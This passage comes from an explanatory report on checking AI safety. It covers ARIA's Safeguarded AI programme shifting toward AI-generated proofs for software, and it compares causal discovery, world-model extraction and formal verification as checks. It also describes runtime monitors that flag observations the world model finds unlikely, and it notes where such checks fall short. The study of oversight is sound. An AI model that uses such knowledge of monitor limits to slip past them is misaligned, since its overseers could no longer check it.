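The programme has since narrowed. ARIA (2025) says it dropped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected general AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan by the programme's new director, Ammann, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more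 resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. ARIA also accepts applications for a small number of further projects and reviews them every quarter.

The new focus avoids much of the problem of modelling a complex world, although that problem was not one of ARIA's two reasons for the change. A proof about a program needs a model of the computer that runs it, and engineers designed that computer. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Success with software would not show that anyone can validate a model of an economy or a hospital.

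ARIA expects AI to write most of the proofs, which leaves people to audit the specifications and assumptions. Ammann's plan therefore includes tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An outsider also needs evidence that a proof applies to the version of the system in use. Similarly, a reader of the one-page record needs to know which version of the harness it describes.

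### Choosing a check

The three methods need different kinds of access, and each takes part of the frame as given:

| Method | What the checker needs | What it can test | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | Power to change how actions affect the world, and a system that learns of each change | Which variables are decisions, and what they aim at | The list of variables |
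| Recovering a world model | Answers to many either-or goals from a competent agent | The probabilities the agent acts on | The lists of states and actions |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A world model that people can read, and a formal specification | Whether the system is safe if the model is true | The world model and the specification |

A developer with a good simulator can run the interventions easily. A customer who rents a commercial model usually cannot retrain it or see inside it, but can ask it questions. For a narrow controller in well-understood machinery, a proof may be the best choice, because engineers can model the machinery by hand.

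Richens and colleagues suggest combining two of these methods by extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's safety. This could help when an agent understands its surroundings better than its supervisors do. An expert could read through an extracted model with a few thousand probabilities, but not one with billions. The model would also cover only the states and actions the questioner had listed, and would include any mistakes in the agent's beliefs.

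Ammann's plan also includes a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues' robot used situational confidence to detect when its objectives explained people's behavior poorly. If the road model gives almost no probability to a horse on the motorway, the car should slow down and alert its engineers when one appears. This works only if the car's sensors and outcome categories distinguish a horse from an ordinary vehicle.
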